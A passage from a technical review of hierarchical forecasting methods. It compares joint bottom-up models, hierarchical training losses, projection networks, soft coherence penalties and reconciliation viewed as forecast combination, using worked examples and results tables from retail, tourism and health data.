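In Girolimetto and colleagues' own demonstration, machine learning lost. They forecast electricity use in seven Italian zones from hourly to daily totals and scored the national figures. The numbers are errors relative to the base forecasts:

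| | First day, hourly | First day, daily total | Second day, hourly | Second day, daily total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shrunk matrix | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Machine learning | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.43 |

The linear method also did better at all six levels between hourly and daily. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain this, since 179 days of past forecasts give 4,296 hourly records per zone. The models were trained on forecasts made one day ahead, which may be why they did so much worse on the second day. But the test covered only two days in June 2025, so the figures for daily totals are based on very few forecasts.

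## Forecasting the most detailed level well and adding up

Most of the methods described so far forecast several levels and then need a further step to make the forecasts agree. A firm could skip that step by forecasting only its most detailed series and adding up. Plain bottom-up forecasting does this, but it often gives poor totals. Its defenders blame the models rather than the adding up, because plain bottom-up fits a separate model to each series and ignores the others. They propose a single model for all the bottom-level series, trained in a way that takes the rest of the hierarchy into account.

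### Why the bottom level can be enough

Bertani, Jensen and Satopää (2025), in *Joint Bottom-Up Method for Probabilistic Forecasting of Hierarchical Time Series*, prove that knowing the joint distribution of the bottom-level series is enough to forecast every level of the hierarchy. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values, such as sales of 57 in region A and 47 in region B. Every total is a sum of bottom-level values, so these probabilities also determine the probabilities of all the totals.

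Separate models cannot provide this joint distribution because they neither use one series' past to forecast another's future nor estimate how errors are correlated across series.

Ignoring the correlation between forecast errors matters a great deal for totals, because errors that move together cancel less when added. If two bottom-level forecasts are unbiased and each has an error variance of 9, the error variance of their sum is 18 when the errors are independent and 34.2 when their correlation is 0.9. A forecaster who wrongly assumed independence would give a 95% interval of 8.3 either side of the forecast total instead of 11.5, and it would contain the actual total only about 84% of the time.

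Knowing the correlation corrects the interval but doesn't make the total more accurate. For that, the model has to predict part of what the errors have in common. Take 100 stores whose forecasts each have an error variance of 9, of which 0.9 comes from a shared cause, such as the weather, and 8.1 from the store itself. The error variance of the total is

$$100 \times 8.1 + 100^2 \times 0.9 = 9{,}810,$$

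and the shared cause accounts for 92% of it. If a better model removes half of the shared variance, each store's error variance falls from 9 to 8.55, a gain of 5%. The total's falls to 5,310, a gain of 46%. A model that works only at the bottom can therefore improve the top most. But the signal that matters most for the total is also faint in every single store, so a model that learns from single stores may never find it.

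### A joint model of the bottom series

The joint bottom-up method of Bertani and colleagues forecasts each series from its own past values and those of the other series:

$$y_{m,t} = \sum_p \beta_{mp}\,x_{mp,t} + \varepsilon_{m,t}, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, \Sigma).$$

Here $x_{mp,t}$ are the past values the model uses for series $m$, $\beta_{mp}$ are their weights, and $\Sigma$ describes how errors in the same month vary together.

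The weights are hard to estimate because there are far more of them than observations. The Australian tourism data have 308 bottom-level series, and using the last 12 months of every series to predict every other requires 1,138,368 weights. A training window of 96 months contains fewer than 30,000 observations. A quick filter therefore keeps only the 12 or 24 most useful past values for predicting each series. Prior distributions then pull the remaining weights and the correlations in $\Sigma$ toward zero, with the least useful weights pulled hardest. The method draws many possible futures for all the bottom-level series together and adds up each one, so every draw is coherent.

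On simulated data, the method was the most accurate at every level, and much more accurate than MinT. The test favoured the method because the data came from a model of the same kind and the MinT forecasts could not use past values of other series.

The tourism data are a fairer test. Bertani and colleagues forecast up to 12 months ahead from 157 rolling windows and scored the whole forecast distribution, rewarding forecasts that were narrow and close to the outcome. With 24 past values per series, the joint method beat plain bottom-up by at least 17% at every level. It was at least 6% better than MinT and a related method that also models dependence. With only 12 past values, it was slightly better at the bottom level and worse at all the others. Using fewer inputs guards against noise in the detailed series, but it can leave out links between series that matter for the totals.

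The second application was to monthly sales of 149 hobby products at Walmart, with a hierarchy over time from months to half-years. The joint method was the most accurate for every period except half-years, where two reconciliation methods did slightly better. The gains were smaller, about 4% on average. The joint method was 26% more accurate than a version of itself that assumed uncorrelated errors. Sales of these products are more strongly correlated than tourism flows are (0.36 on average against 0.10, ignoring signs).

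Bertani and colleagues also used the Walmart forecasts to set stock levels meant to keep the number of products out of stock at once below a chosen limit. Every method exceeded the limit too often, but the joint method came closest to the target. Most of the others failed almost completely when the limit was strict.

These comparisons are with other coherent forecasts. Plain bottom-up leaves the bottom-level base forecasts unchanged, so beating it shows that the joint method improved on them. The comparisons do not include unadjusted forecasts for the higher levels, so they don't show whether the joint method passes the second test of balance there.

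### Training one model on errors at every level

A cheaper approach keeps a single model for the bottom-level series but changes what counts as an error during training. Sprangers, Wadman and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical forecasting at scale*, add up the model's forecasts after each training step and score the results at every level. For forecasts of a single period, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i \frac{(y_i - \tilde{y}_i)^2}{2\,\ell\,n_i}, \qquad \tilde{y} = S\hat{b},$$

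where $\hat{b}$ holds the bottom-level forecasts, $\ell$ is the number of levels and $n_i$ is the number of bottom-level series that series $i$ contains. Without the division by $n_i$, errors in the large totals would swamp the rest.

The two-region firm shows the effect. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the amounts by which the regional forecasts are too high. Training changes region A's forecast in proportion to the derivative of the loss, which is

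$$\frac{f_A + f_B}{4} + \frac{f_A}{2}.$$

If both forecasts are 3 too high, the derivative is 3, as with an ordinary squared-error loss. If A is 3 too high and B is 3 too low, the errors cancel in the total and the derivative is only 1.5, while the ordinary loss still gives 3. Training therefore corrects errors that accumulate more strongly than errors that cancel. In the example of the 100 stores, this gives the shared cause much more influence.

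Sprangers and colleagues tested the loss on the M5 data with LightGBM, a tree-based learner similar to XGBoost. They also trained separate models for each of the 12 levels and reconciled those forecasts. The root mean squared errors for 28 days of forecasts were:

| | Product (most detailed) | Department | Category | Store total | State total | Grand total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, unadjusted | 2.11 | 835 | 1,417 | 474 | 1,269 | 3,339 |
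| Separate models, then MinT | 2.11 | 667 | 1,397 | 405 | 1,091 | 2,706 |
| Bottom-up, ordinary loss | 2.11 | 580 | 1,096 | 416 | 997 | 2,086 |
| Bottom-up, hierarchical loss | 2.11 | 511 | 882 | 388 | 878 | 1,819 |

Compared with the ordinary loss, the hierarchical loss left the error at the most detailed level unchanged and cut the other errors in the table by 7% to 20%. Its forecasts were at least as accurate as the unadjusted forecasts at all 12 levels, so they were balanced on this measure. On mean absolute error, though, the unadjusted forecasts were about 2% better at two of the three product levels.

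The separate models were a weak baseline for the grand total, though. A tree model trained on that single series has little data, and its error was 60% higher than that of simply adding up product forecasts. Sprangers and colleagues repeated the training ten times with different random seeds but tested on only one 28-day period, so the figures for the grand total could be partly due to luck.

Two further experiments suggest that the choice of hierarchy matters. Compared with the ordinary loss, training with the real product hierarchy reduced the error over all series by 13%, but training with randomly invented product groups increased it by 5%. Adding weekly, monthly and yearly totals to the real hierarchy increased it by 33%, again compared with the ordinary loss. The gain from the real hierarchy came almost entirely in the last two weeks of the forecast. The model forecasts one day at a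 time and uses its own forecasts as inputs for later days, so shared errors may build up, and the new loss may limit that build-up.

Sprangers and colleagues then tested the loss on data from the online retailer bol, which forecasts weekly demand for about five million products. The company's existing model used the Tweedie loss, which suits data with many zeros. Compared with that model, the hierarchical loss reduced the mean absolute error by about 10% for products, 5% for product groups and 4% to 7% for groups of products with similar seasons. The root mean squared error fell by only 1% to 2% on average.

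Little of this gain can be clearly attributed to the hierarchy, because an ordinary squared-error loss also beat the Tweedie loss at most horizons. Sprangers and colleagues suggest that the new loss had less hierarchical structure to use at bol, with four levels, than in M5, with twelve. The Tweedie loss was still up to 5% better for products that sell more than 100 units a week, which make up 0.4% of the weekly records but 18% of the units sold.

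### Building the projection into training

Neural networks allow another approach, which keeps forecasts for all levels but moves the adjustment into the model. Rangapuram, Werner and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Learning of Coherent Probabilistic Forecasts for Hierarchical Time Series*, train a network in four steps:

1. The network reads the recent values of all series and outputs a mean and a variance for each series at every level.
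2. The method draws random numbers from a standard normal distribution, then scales and shifts them to match these means and variances.
3. A projection moves each set of values to the nearest coherent set.
4. The method scores the coherent values and adjusts the network to improve the score.

Step 4 is possible because the method draws the random numbers separately from the network's outputs, a technique called the reparameterization trick. Once the random numbers are fixed, the coherent values are a smooth function of the network's outputs, so a computer can calculate how changing each output would change the score. The network learns to produce forecasts that are good after the adjustment, whereas the models in ordinary reconciliation learn without regard to it. The projection doesn't limit which coherent point forecasts the network can make, because it leaves coherent forecasts unchanged.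 *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) extends the idea to other constraints, such as conservation laws in physics.

Amazon's article *New take on hierarchical time series forecasting improves accuracy*, by some of the same researchers, reports that the network beat nine other methods on four of five datasets, improving on the next best by 6% to 19%. It also reports consistent gains at the lowest level, which it attributes to the projection sharing information from the higher levels, which are often easier to forecast.

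A later comparison was less favourable. Négiar, Olivares and colleagues (2023), in *CLOVER*, reran the network against their own, which returns to modelling only the bottom level. CLOVER's forecasts for the bottom-level series are

$$\hat{b} = \mu + \sigma z + F\epsilon,$$

where $z$ is random variation specific to each series and $\epsilon$ is variation that several series share, in amounts set by $F$. Two series with an error variance of 9 and a correlation of 0.9 would each have a specific variance of 0.9 and a shared one of 8.1. The method sets negative values to zero, adds up, and trains on the errors at all levels.

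The table shows forecast errors at the highest and lowest levels, relative to those of unadjusted ARIMA forecasts. The error measure is the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the absolute error to forecast distributions. A value above 1 means the forecasts are worse than the unadjusted ones.

| Data | Projection network, top | Projection network, bottom | CLOVER, top | CLOVER, bottom |
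|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian employment | 3.06 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 0.99 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Tourism, monthly | 3.20 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| San Francisco traffic | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Wikipedia views | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Favorita grocery sales | 1.51 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The projection network improved the forecasts at every level of the traffic and Wikipedia data, but in the other four cases it was worse than the unadjusted forecasts at the top level, about three times worse in two of them. CLOVER improved the forecasts at every level in four of the six cases. On the monthly tourism data it was worse only for the national total, by a margin within the variation between its training runs. It clearly failed on employment, the smallest dataset, where ARIMA followed by a form of MinT was best overall. A competitor ran the projection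 network for this comparison, so the results may understate its accuracy.

Négiar and colleagues object that the projection network draws each series independently and links them only through the projection. The objection is reasonable for large hierarchies. In the monthly tourism data, the network outputs 555 variances for each month, and the projection has to turn these into 304 bottom-level variances and 46,056 correlations.

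However, modeling the variation that series share is not enough on its own. *Probabilistic hierarchical forecasting with deep Poisson mixtures* also models the bottom series jointly, but its network does not use other series' past values as inputs. On the traffic data, its overall error was 21% higher than that of unadjusted ARIMA. CLOVER does use other series' past values, and in a separate test on the same data, adding them reduced its error by 66%.

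### Noise, cost and signals that only totals show

The case against starting from the bottom is strongest for retail data, because most items sell nothing in a given store on most days. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani, 2026) forecasts only about 0.3% of the series, all of them smooth totals. It reconciles these forecasts, draws possible totals from them and splits each total at random. If two items together sell 3 units, the possible splits are 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0, with probabilities based on the items' joint history. Adding up the split values gives coherent forecasts for every level.

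On the M5 and Favorita data, this method had the lowest average error across levels of the methods compared, and it would have come 11th of 892 teams in the M5 contest for forecasting uncertainty. Running it on the M5 data took about five minutes on a laptop. The results show that a forecaster does not need to forecast noisy items one by one, but they don't refute the argument for joint modelling. Zambon and colleagues also model how the items' sales move together, and they warn that assuming independence usually understates the uncertainty of totals. Like other methods that use historical shares, theirs cannot predict the effect of a price cut on a single item.

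Computing time is a serious objection to the full joint model. For the 308 tourism series, the method of Bertani and colleagues took 7.2 hours on a laptop, while many competing methods took minutes. For larger hierarchies, they suggest splitting the bottom series into groups and treating the groups as independent. This brings back the independence assumption that the method was meant to remove, though only between groups. Networks that take in and forecast all series at once also grow with the hierarchy.

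The hierarchical loss scales much better. On the full M5 data, training took 318 seconds, compared with 173 for the ordinary loss and about ten hours for separate models at every level. Forecasting took 11 seconds, compared with 305 for separate models with MinT. But the method produces only point forecasts, so it doesn't estimate how uncertain a total is.

Neither approach fully solves the problem that some signals are visible only in totals. The hierarchical loss penalizes errors in the totals, but it does not give the model the missing inputs. In the M5 test, the model for each product used that product's own past sales, its prices and the calendar, so it could not respond to a recent change in total sales that did not show up in the product's own sales.

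The joint model can in principle detect such a change through the other series, but it doesn't always. Bertani and colleagues tested this on the tourism data by fitting their model separately at every level and reconciling the results with MinT. This tended to worsen the forecast distributions but improve the point forecasts. Their theorem assumes the true joint distribution, and a linear model with 24 inputs per series only approximates it, so models of the higher levels can still help. A planner who needs only point forecasts may therefore gain from reconciling the forecasts afterwards, even with a good joint model.

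Higher levels can also help when the forecasts aren't adjusted. *Hierarchical Proxy Modeling for Improved HPO* (2022) uses forecasts from higher levels as stand-ins for the unknown future when choosing the settings of the lower-level models. With this method, ordinary machine-learning models beat the winning entry of the M5 accuracy contest.

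## Allowing forecasts not to add up exactly

The methods described so far remove discrepancies, or at least reduce them. Kolassa (2022) objects in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, a reply to Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes, that many useful forecasts should not add up.

### Means add up, medians usually don't

A point forecast reduces a distribution of possible sales to one number, and the best number depends on how the firm measures errors. The mean has the smallest expected squared error, and the median has the smallest expected absolute error. Raising a forecast by one unit adds a unit of absolute error for every outcome below it and removes one for every outcome above it, so the forecast stops improving once half of the probability lies on each side. The mean of total sales always equals the sum of the means of its parts, but this generally isn't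 true of medians.

Suppose two products sell independently of each other, and each sells 0 units a day with probability 0.6 and 10 units with probability 0.4. The median for each product is 0. The total is 0 with probability 0.36, 10 with probability 0.48 and 20 with probability 0.16, so its median is 10. The forecasts of 0, 0 and 10 do not add up, even though all three follow correctly from the same beliefs about the future.

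The expected absolute errors of these forecasts are 4, 4 and 5.2, which sum to 13.2. The lowest total for any coherent set of forecasts is 15.2, which 5, 5 and 10 achieve. Requiring the firm's forecasts to add up exactly therefore raises their total expected absolute error by 15%. It doesn't raise expected squared error, because the forecasts that minimize it are the means, 4, 4 and 8, which already add up.

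Percentage errors make the conflict worse. The MAPE gives more weight to days with low sales, so the best forecast is lower than the median. To find it, a forecaster divides the probability of each outcome by the outcome itself and takes the median of the result. This requires products that always sell something, and Kolassa uses two whose sales have the density $y e^{-y}$, with a mean of 2 and a long tail of high values. Dividing by $y$ leaves $e^{-y}$, which has a median of 0.69. The table shows the forecasts that minimise each error measure:

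| Error measure | Each product | Sum of both | Total, independent | Total, correlation 0.78 | Total, correlation −0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute | 1.68 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 3.42 | 3.83 |
| Percentage | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 3.56 |

The product forecasts with the lowest MAPE add up to 1.39, about a third of the expected total. The discrepancy also depends on how the products' sales move together, so no fixed correction removes it. Forecasts with the lowest MAPE would be coherent for products that always sell in the same proportion, though few real products do. Kolassa's claim that they are never coherent is therefore slightly too strong.

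Kolassa concludes that forecasters should judge coherent forecasts by squared error, or by absolute error if the distributions are symmetric. This contradicts Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes' recommendation of the MASE, which is a scaled absolute error. The disagreement matters most for single items in single stores, whose sales distributions are far from symmetric. Kolassa would prefer forecasters to predict the joint distribution of all series, as Bertani and colleagues do, and derive from it the number needed for each decision. Every possible future in such a distribution adds up, even though the medians do not.

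### Decisions that need different numbers

The direction of the discrepancy between the two products and their total can also change with the decision. A shop that wants enough stock to cover demand on at least 80% of days needs 10 units of each product, or 20 in all. If the products are interchangeable, it needs only 10 in all, because total demand is at most 10 on 84% of days. The 80% stock level for the total is therefore lower than the sum for the products, while the median forecast of the total is higher than the sum of the product medians. Forcing the total to equal the sum in either case would give at least one planner the wrong number.

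Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen conclude in *Forecasting hierarchies* that planners should not reconcile blindly. A supermarket needs hourly forecasts for the deli counter, daily ones for the shelves and weekly totals for planning promotions. A bakery needs a forecast for each kind of muffin to plan its baking, but only one flour forecast to place its order. If the flour keeps for weeks, a small mismatch between the flour and muffin forecasts does no harm.

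They also warn that a manager whose bonus depends on the MAPE of coherent forecasts has a reason to forecast low, since low forecasts do well on that measure. If the forecasts also determine orders, the shop will run out of stock.

They do treat inconsistency as a problem when decisions are connected. If a warehouse bases its weekly orders on one forecast and its daily shipments on another that disagrees with it, the orders and shipments will not match. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether anyone will compare the two forecasts or move goods, money or staff between plans based on them.

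### Records that do not add up

Forecasts also shouldn't always have to add up exactly, because the records themselves may not. *When Rigidity Hurts* (Kamarthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of American flu rates, which agencies collect for states, regions and the whole country. Late reports, revisions and measurement errors make the levels inconsistent.

The guarantees for OLS and MinT assume that the actual values add up. Suppose the two-region firm records sales of 100 in total, 60 in region A and 50 in region B, because region B counted some orders twice. Base forecasts of 100, 60 and 50 would match these records exactly, and OLS would move each one 3.33 away from its recorded value. The firm could correct the records first, as Stone and Meade did for the national accounts, but someone forecasting an epidemic may not have time to do that.

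### A penalty in place of a rule

Soft coherence means making discrepancies costly without forbidding them. For the firm's base forecasts, a forecaster could minimise

$$(x_{\text{Total}} - 100)^2 + (x_A - 60)^2 + (x_B - 50)^2 + \lambda\,(x_{\text{Total}} - x_A - x_B)^2.$$

The remaining discrepancy is $-10/(1 + 3\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0$ nothing changes. With $\lambda = 1$ the forecasts become 102.5, 57.5 and 47.5, and the discrepancy shrinks to −2.5. As $\lambda$ grows, the result approaches OLS. Neural methods usually add such a penalty to the training loss, so the network learns to make forecasts that nearly add up.

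The method of Kamarthi and colleagues, PROFHiT, works in three steps:

1. A neural network reads the past of all series and outputs a mean and a variance for each series.
2. A refinement step replaces each mean with a weighted average of that mean and a combination of all the series' means. The network learns the weights.
3. Training favours forecasts that gave the actual values a high probability, and penalises parents whose distribution differs from that of the sum of their children.

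For a parent with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the penalty is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - m)^2}{4s^2} + \frac{s^2 + (\mu - m)^2}{4\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2},$$

where $m$ is the sum of the children's means and $s^2$ the sum of their variances. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

Using the sum of the variances assumes that the children's errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, as in the earlier example where the sum had a variance of 34.2 instead of 18, a network that forecast all three variances correctly would still receive a penalty of 0.11.

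Kamarthi and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that add up exactly and two that do not, the flu rates and a survey of Covid symptoms. The table shows the continuous ranked probability score, averaged over all levels (lower is better):

| | Tourism | Employment | Wikipedia | Flu | Covid survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar network, no hierarchy | 0.21 | 0.071 | 0.287 | 0.460 | 5.53 |
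| Same, then MinT | 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.243 | 0.630 | 5.39 |
| Projection network | 0.15 | 0.034 | 0.211 | 0.420 | 4.12 |
| PROFHiT | 0.12 | 0.026 | 0.184 | 0.250 | 1.43 |
| PROFHiT without the penalty | 0.18 | 0.043 | 0.227 | 0.248 | 1.17 |

On every dataset, PROFHiT beat the methods that enforce exact agreement, with the widest margins on the flu and Covid data, which do not add up. But the last row does not support crediting the soft penalty for this, because the method scored slightly better without it on those two datasets. The penalty lowered the error by 19% to 40% on the other three, where the actual values do add up and a strict rule would be reasonable too. Kamarthi and colleagues did not test a strict version of their own network, which would have shown whether the soft penalty explains its advantage over the strict methods.

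The penalty made the stated uncertainty more reliable on all five datasets. The average gap between the stated and actual coverage of the prediction intervals fell from 0.16 to 0.04 for flu and from 0.24 to 0.08 for the Covid survey. The refinement step also adapted to the data, with an average weight on a series' own forecast of between 0.31 and 0.42 where the records add up and between 0.76 and 0.79 where they don't.

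#### Agreement on new data

A penalty on the training forecasts does not ensure that later forecasts nearly add up. Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025), in *CoRe*, therefore penalise the network's last layer, which computes the forecasts as $\hat{y} = Wz + c$ from internal signals $z$. Their penalty is

$$\|W - AW\| + \|c - Ac\|,$$

where $A$ replaces every series with the sum of its bottom-level series. If it is zero, the forecasts add up for any input, including conditions that the network has never seen. If it is small, large discrepancies are unlikely.

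On data that add up, this was about as accurate as an exact projection for traffic and employment, and had less than half the projection's error for tourism (0.37 against 0.80, relative to actual values). Cristian and colleagues then deleted a random fifth of the bottom-level series, so the rest no longer summed to the totals. After that, the average squared error was 37% lower than the projection's for traffic and 12% lower for employment, but for tourism a network with no coherence term was the most accurate overall. Deleting a fifth of the series is a harsh test for strict methods, because a forecaster who knew of the gap could add a series for the missing part.

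The Bayesian penalty on discrepancies also had an advantage on simulated data with measurement noise, but a much smaller one. Its scaled error was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for MinT.

#### How much the penalty achieves

Lino, Tavares and colleagues (2026) varied the weight of the penalty in *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Coherent Emergency Department Forecasting*. Their network forecasts daily emergency visits in Portugal up to 28 days ahead, first for the country, then for 5 regions and then for 81 hospitals, and each forecast feeds into the next. The loss gives weight $\alpha$ to discrepancies and $1 - \alpha$ to forecast errors.

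With no penalty, the sums of the lower-level forecasts were within 3.0% of the forecasts above them, on average. At the chosen penalty weight of 0.3, the gap was 2.8% and the average forecast error fell from 7.13% to 7.06%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the network's structure probably explains most of the near agreement. Raising the weight to 0.999 cut the gap to 0.65% but raised the hospitals' error from 10.9% to 11.9%.

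A soft penalty can also be applied to quantities that need not add up, such as medians. *Improving Coherence in Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting using Structured Temporal Fusion* (Pakhle, 2026) trains a network to forecast the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of each series, and penalises the squared gap between a parent's forecast and the sum of its children's. The method's point forecast is normally the median. For the two products that sell 0 or 10, the correct medians would incur a penalty of 100 a day, and the network could reduce it only by making its medians wrong. Pakhle reports better accuracy than classical reconciliation on retail and energy data. The conflict may be mild when the penalty has a small weight or the distributions are nearly symmetric, but it would be serious for rarely sold items.

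### The case for exact agreement

A soft method leaves any remaining discrepancy for someone else to resolve. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the regions would plan for 105 units and finance would budget for 102.5. Someone would then have to cut the regional plans or find more money, probably by hand and without the error records that WLS or MinT would use. In the Portuguese forecasts, the hospital figures added up to a national number about 3% away from the direct national forecast, a difference of roughly 500 patients a day.

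Forecasts used for budgets, shared stock or accounts usually have to add up exactly. In national accounts, an entry that nearly matches its counterpart is still an error. *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* (2024), which includes a case study on semiconductor revenues, treats coherent forecasts and plans as essential to a company's unified operational strategy.

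Forecasts can also be made to add up exactly without much computation. A projection inside a neural network requires inverting a matrix whose size grows with the number of series, and the network must repeat this whenever the hierarchy changes during training. *Learning to Forecast on Multiple Spatiotemporal Hierarchies* (2026) avoids the inversion by working down the hierarchy one level at a time. Its method divides each parent's forecast among its children, then uses the children's own forecasts to shift amounts between them without changing the sum. For the firm, an equal split of 100 would give each region 50, and corrections of +5 and −5 would change these forecasts to 55 and 45.

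These arguments concern expected amounts of goods, money or people, and Kolassa also accepts that forecasts of expected amounts should add up. A firm can therefore use one coherent set of mean forecasts for its budgets and transfers, and separate quantile forecasts for its safety stocks. Soft coherence is easier to justify when the records are inconsistent and nobody has to allocate anything, as when health officials watch flu rates in several regions.

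### When the error measure decides the result

Whether reconciliation appears to help can depend entirely on the error measure. Suppose a forecaster uses the medians 0, 0 and 10 as base forecasts for the two products and their total. OLS changes them to 3.33, 3.33 and 6.67. The expected errors are:

| | Absolute error, each product | Absolute error, total | Squared error, each product | Squared error, total |
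|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medians | 4.00 | 5.20 | 40.0 | 52.0 |
| After OLS | 4.67 | 6.13 | 24.4 | 49.8 |

Reconciliation made every forecast worse by absolute error but better by squared error, because OLS moved the medians toward the means of 4, 4 and 8. This is an improvement only if the goal is to forecast means.

Similar reversals occur with real data. When Kamarthi and colleagues applied MinT to a network's forecasts, the MAPE fell from 2.28% to 1.17% for tourism and from 12.8% to 10.6% for flu, but the probability score more than doubled for tourism and rose by 37% for flu. For employment, the MAPE rose and the probability score fell. This is partly because the probability score also depends on the width of the forecast distribution, which doesn't affect the MAPE. In the Portuguese hospitals, Lino and colleagues' network had an 8% lower average absolute error than N-BEATS, a neural network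 that doesn't use the hierarchy, but a 12% higher root mean squared error.

The problem also affects the promotion forecasts at the Chinese retailer, where WLS sharply raised the MASE for rarely sold items. MASE uses absolute errors, so a forecast of zero scores well for an item that usually sells nothing, even though the warehouse will need some units of it over a month. Part of that increase may therefore come from the measure, and a comparison by squared error could have shown how much.

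## Whether the gain comes from adding up or from pooling information

When reconciliation makes forecasts more accurate, people usually attribute the gain to the adding-up rule. Actual sales always add up, so forecasts that don't must be wrong somewhere, and making them add up should remove some of the error. The other explanation is that reconciliation pools information from different forecasts. *Scaleable Dynamic Forecast Reconciliation* (Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping, 2024) attributes the gain to the general power of forecast combination and to the passing of information from the forecasts of totals to the series below them. The difference matters to a firm whose forecasts already add up, because it could still improve each forecast with information from the others if the gain comes from pooling, but has nothing more to gain if it comes from the rule.

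### Four forecasts for one store

The two explanations are hard to separate because a projection makes the forecasts add up and pools them in one step. For the two-region firm, OLS averages region A's direct forecast of 60 with the indirect forecast of 50 implied by the other two forecasts. Based on the recorded error variances, the direct forecast has a variance of 9 and the indirect forecast has a variance of 4 + 3 = 7. Bates and Granger's 1969 rule for combining two forecasts with uncorrelated errors weights each in inverse proportion to its variance. This gives weights of 7/16 and 9/16 and a combined forecast of 54.375, the same as the MinT forecast.

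Li and colleagues prove that this holds in every hierarchy. For each bottom-level series, they list the different ways to forecast it:

- its own base forecast;
- for each total that contains the series, that total's forecast minus the forecasts of all the other bottom-level series in it;
- for each other subtotal, the grand total minus that subtotal and minus the remaining bottom-level series.

Take the version of the firm with four stores, whose base forecasts are 38 and 26 in region A and 30 and 16 in region B. Let the stores' error variances be 4, 2, 3 and 1, keep 4, 9 and 3 for the total and the two regions, and assume that no errors are correlated. Store 1 then has four candidate forecasts:

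| Candidate for store 1 | Calculation | Forecast | Error variance | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38 | 38 | 4 | 58% |
| Region A minus store 2 | 60 − 26 | 34 | 11 | 16% |
| Total minus the other three stores | 100 − 26 − 30 − 16 | 28 | 10 | 11% |
| Total minus region B and store 2 | 100 − 50 − 26 | 24 | 9 | 15% |

The weighted average is 34.2, and its error variance is 2.3, compared with 4 for the direct forecast. The two candidates that start from the total get less weight than their variances alone would suggest. Both contain the errors of the total and of store 2, so they partly repeat each other. If $Q$ is the covariance matrix of the candidates' errors and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the best weights are

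$$w = \frac{Q^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'Q^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

They always sum to one, though some can be negative when errors are strongly correlated.

Li and colleagues prove that the projections are exactly the sets of such averages. If the base forecasts already add up, all four candidates for store 1 equal 38, so any average of them leaves the forecast unchanged, which makes the adjustment a projection. Conversely, each row of a matrix $G$ with $GS = I$ recovers one store's value from any set of forecasts that adds up. Such a row is itself a candidate, and they show that every candidate is a weighted average of the ones in the list.

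MinT is the set with the best weights, and each store's weights can be found without regard to the other stores. Although the stores' errors all enter the same totals, there is no trade-off between stores, because MinT minimises every series' error variance at once. The labour force data described below have 48 bottom-level series with 16 candidates each, so the weights can be found by solving 48 small problems instead of one with 768 weights.

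A manager who asks why the forecast for store 1 fell can therefore get an answer in four numbers and their weights. Level-conditional averaging gives a similar explanation, as Di Fonzo and Girolimetto discuss, but it sets the weights one level at a time and leaves out the candidate that goes through region B.

### Estimated weights

Treating reconciliation as combination also suggests new ways to stabilise it. Li and colleagues estimate $W$ by shrinking the sample matrix toward a simple model in which errors move together only because of one common factor, the average error across all series. They also add a penalty that pulls the weights toward equality (25% each for store 1), because simple averages often do as well as estimated weights when there is little data.

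They tested these ideas with ARIMA base forecasts on two Australian datasets. The first has 366 days of electricity generation by source, in 23 series. MinT with the usual shrunk matrix cut the average root mean squared error from 11.58 to 11.09, and the best new variant reached 11.06. The second has 163 months of unemployment figures, split by state and by how long people have been looking for work, in 63 series:

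| Method | Total | Duration | State | Duration by state | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 115.57 | 46.41 | 28.85 | 8.19 | 24.84 |
| Level-conditional averaging | 177.10 | 39.45 | 30.98 | 7.74 | 28.57 |
| OLS | 127.69 | 35.48 | 27.29 | 7.47 | 22.95 |
| MinT, usual shrunk matrix | 148.79 | 35.65 | 27.35 | 7.34 | 24.74 |
| MinT, common-factor matrix | 130.71 | 34.39 | 25.00 | 7.26 | 22.60 |
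| Common-factor matrix and penalty | 128.02 | 34.23 | 24.99 | 7.26 | 22.34 |

The common-factor matrix clearly helped, and the penalty added a further gain of about 1%. The penalty helped more with the raw sample matrix, lowering the average error from 24.14 to 22.62. But the best row was selected from 20 variants compared over 21 rounds of forecasting, so part of its lead over OLS could be luck. No method improved the forecast of total unemployment.

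These experiments compare ways of weighting the candidates. They can't show whether the rule or the pooling matters more, because every variant uses both.

### A regression on every forecast

Nguyen and colleagues point out that earlier studies credit the adding-up rule for the gain but nearly always test it on base forecasts that use different information, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the rule and how much from pooling. True conditional expectations add up by themselves when they are based on the same information, so a discrepancy suggests that the forecasts use different information. But forecasts can add up and still leave out useful information. For example, two regional forecasts and a total that all repeat last year's figures add up exactly, yet each ignores most of what the firm knows. Nguyen and colleagues therefore argue that pooling can improve forecasts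 even when they already add up.

MinT uses only part of the information in the forecasts, as they show by rewriting its formula. Let $d$ be the list of current discrepancies and $\hat{b}$ the bottom-level base forecasts. When $W$ is the plain sample matrix of past errors, MinT amounts to

$$\tilde{b} = \hat{b} + \Psi' d,$$

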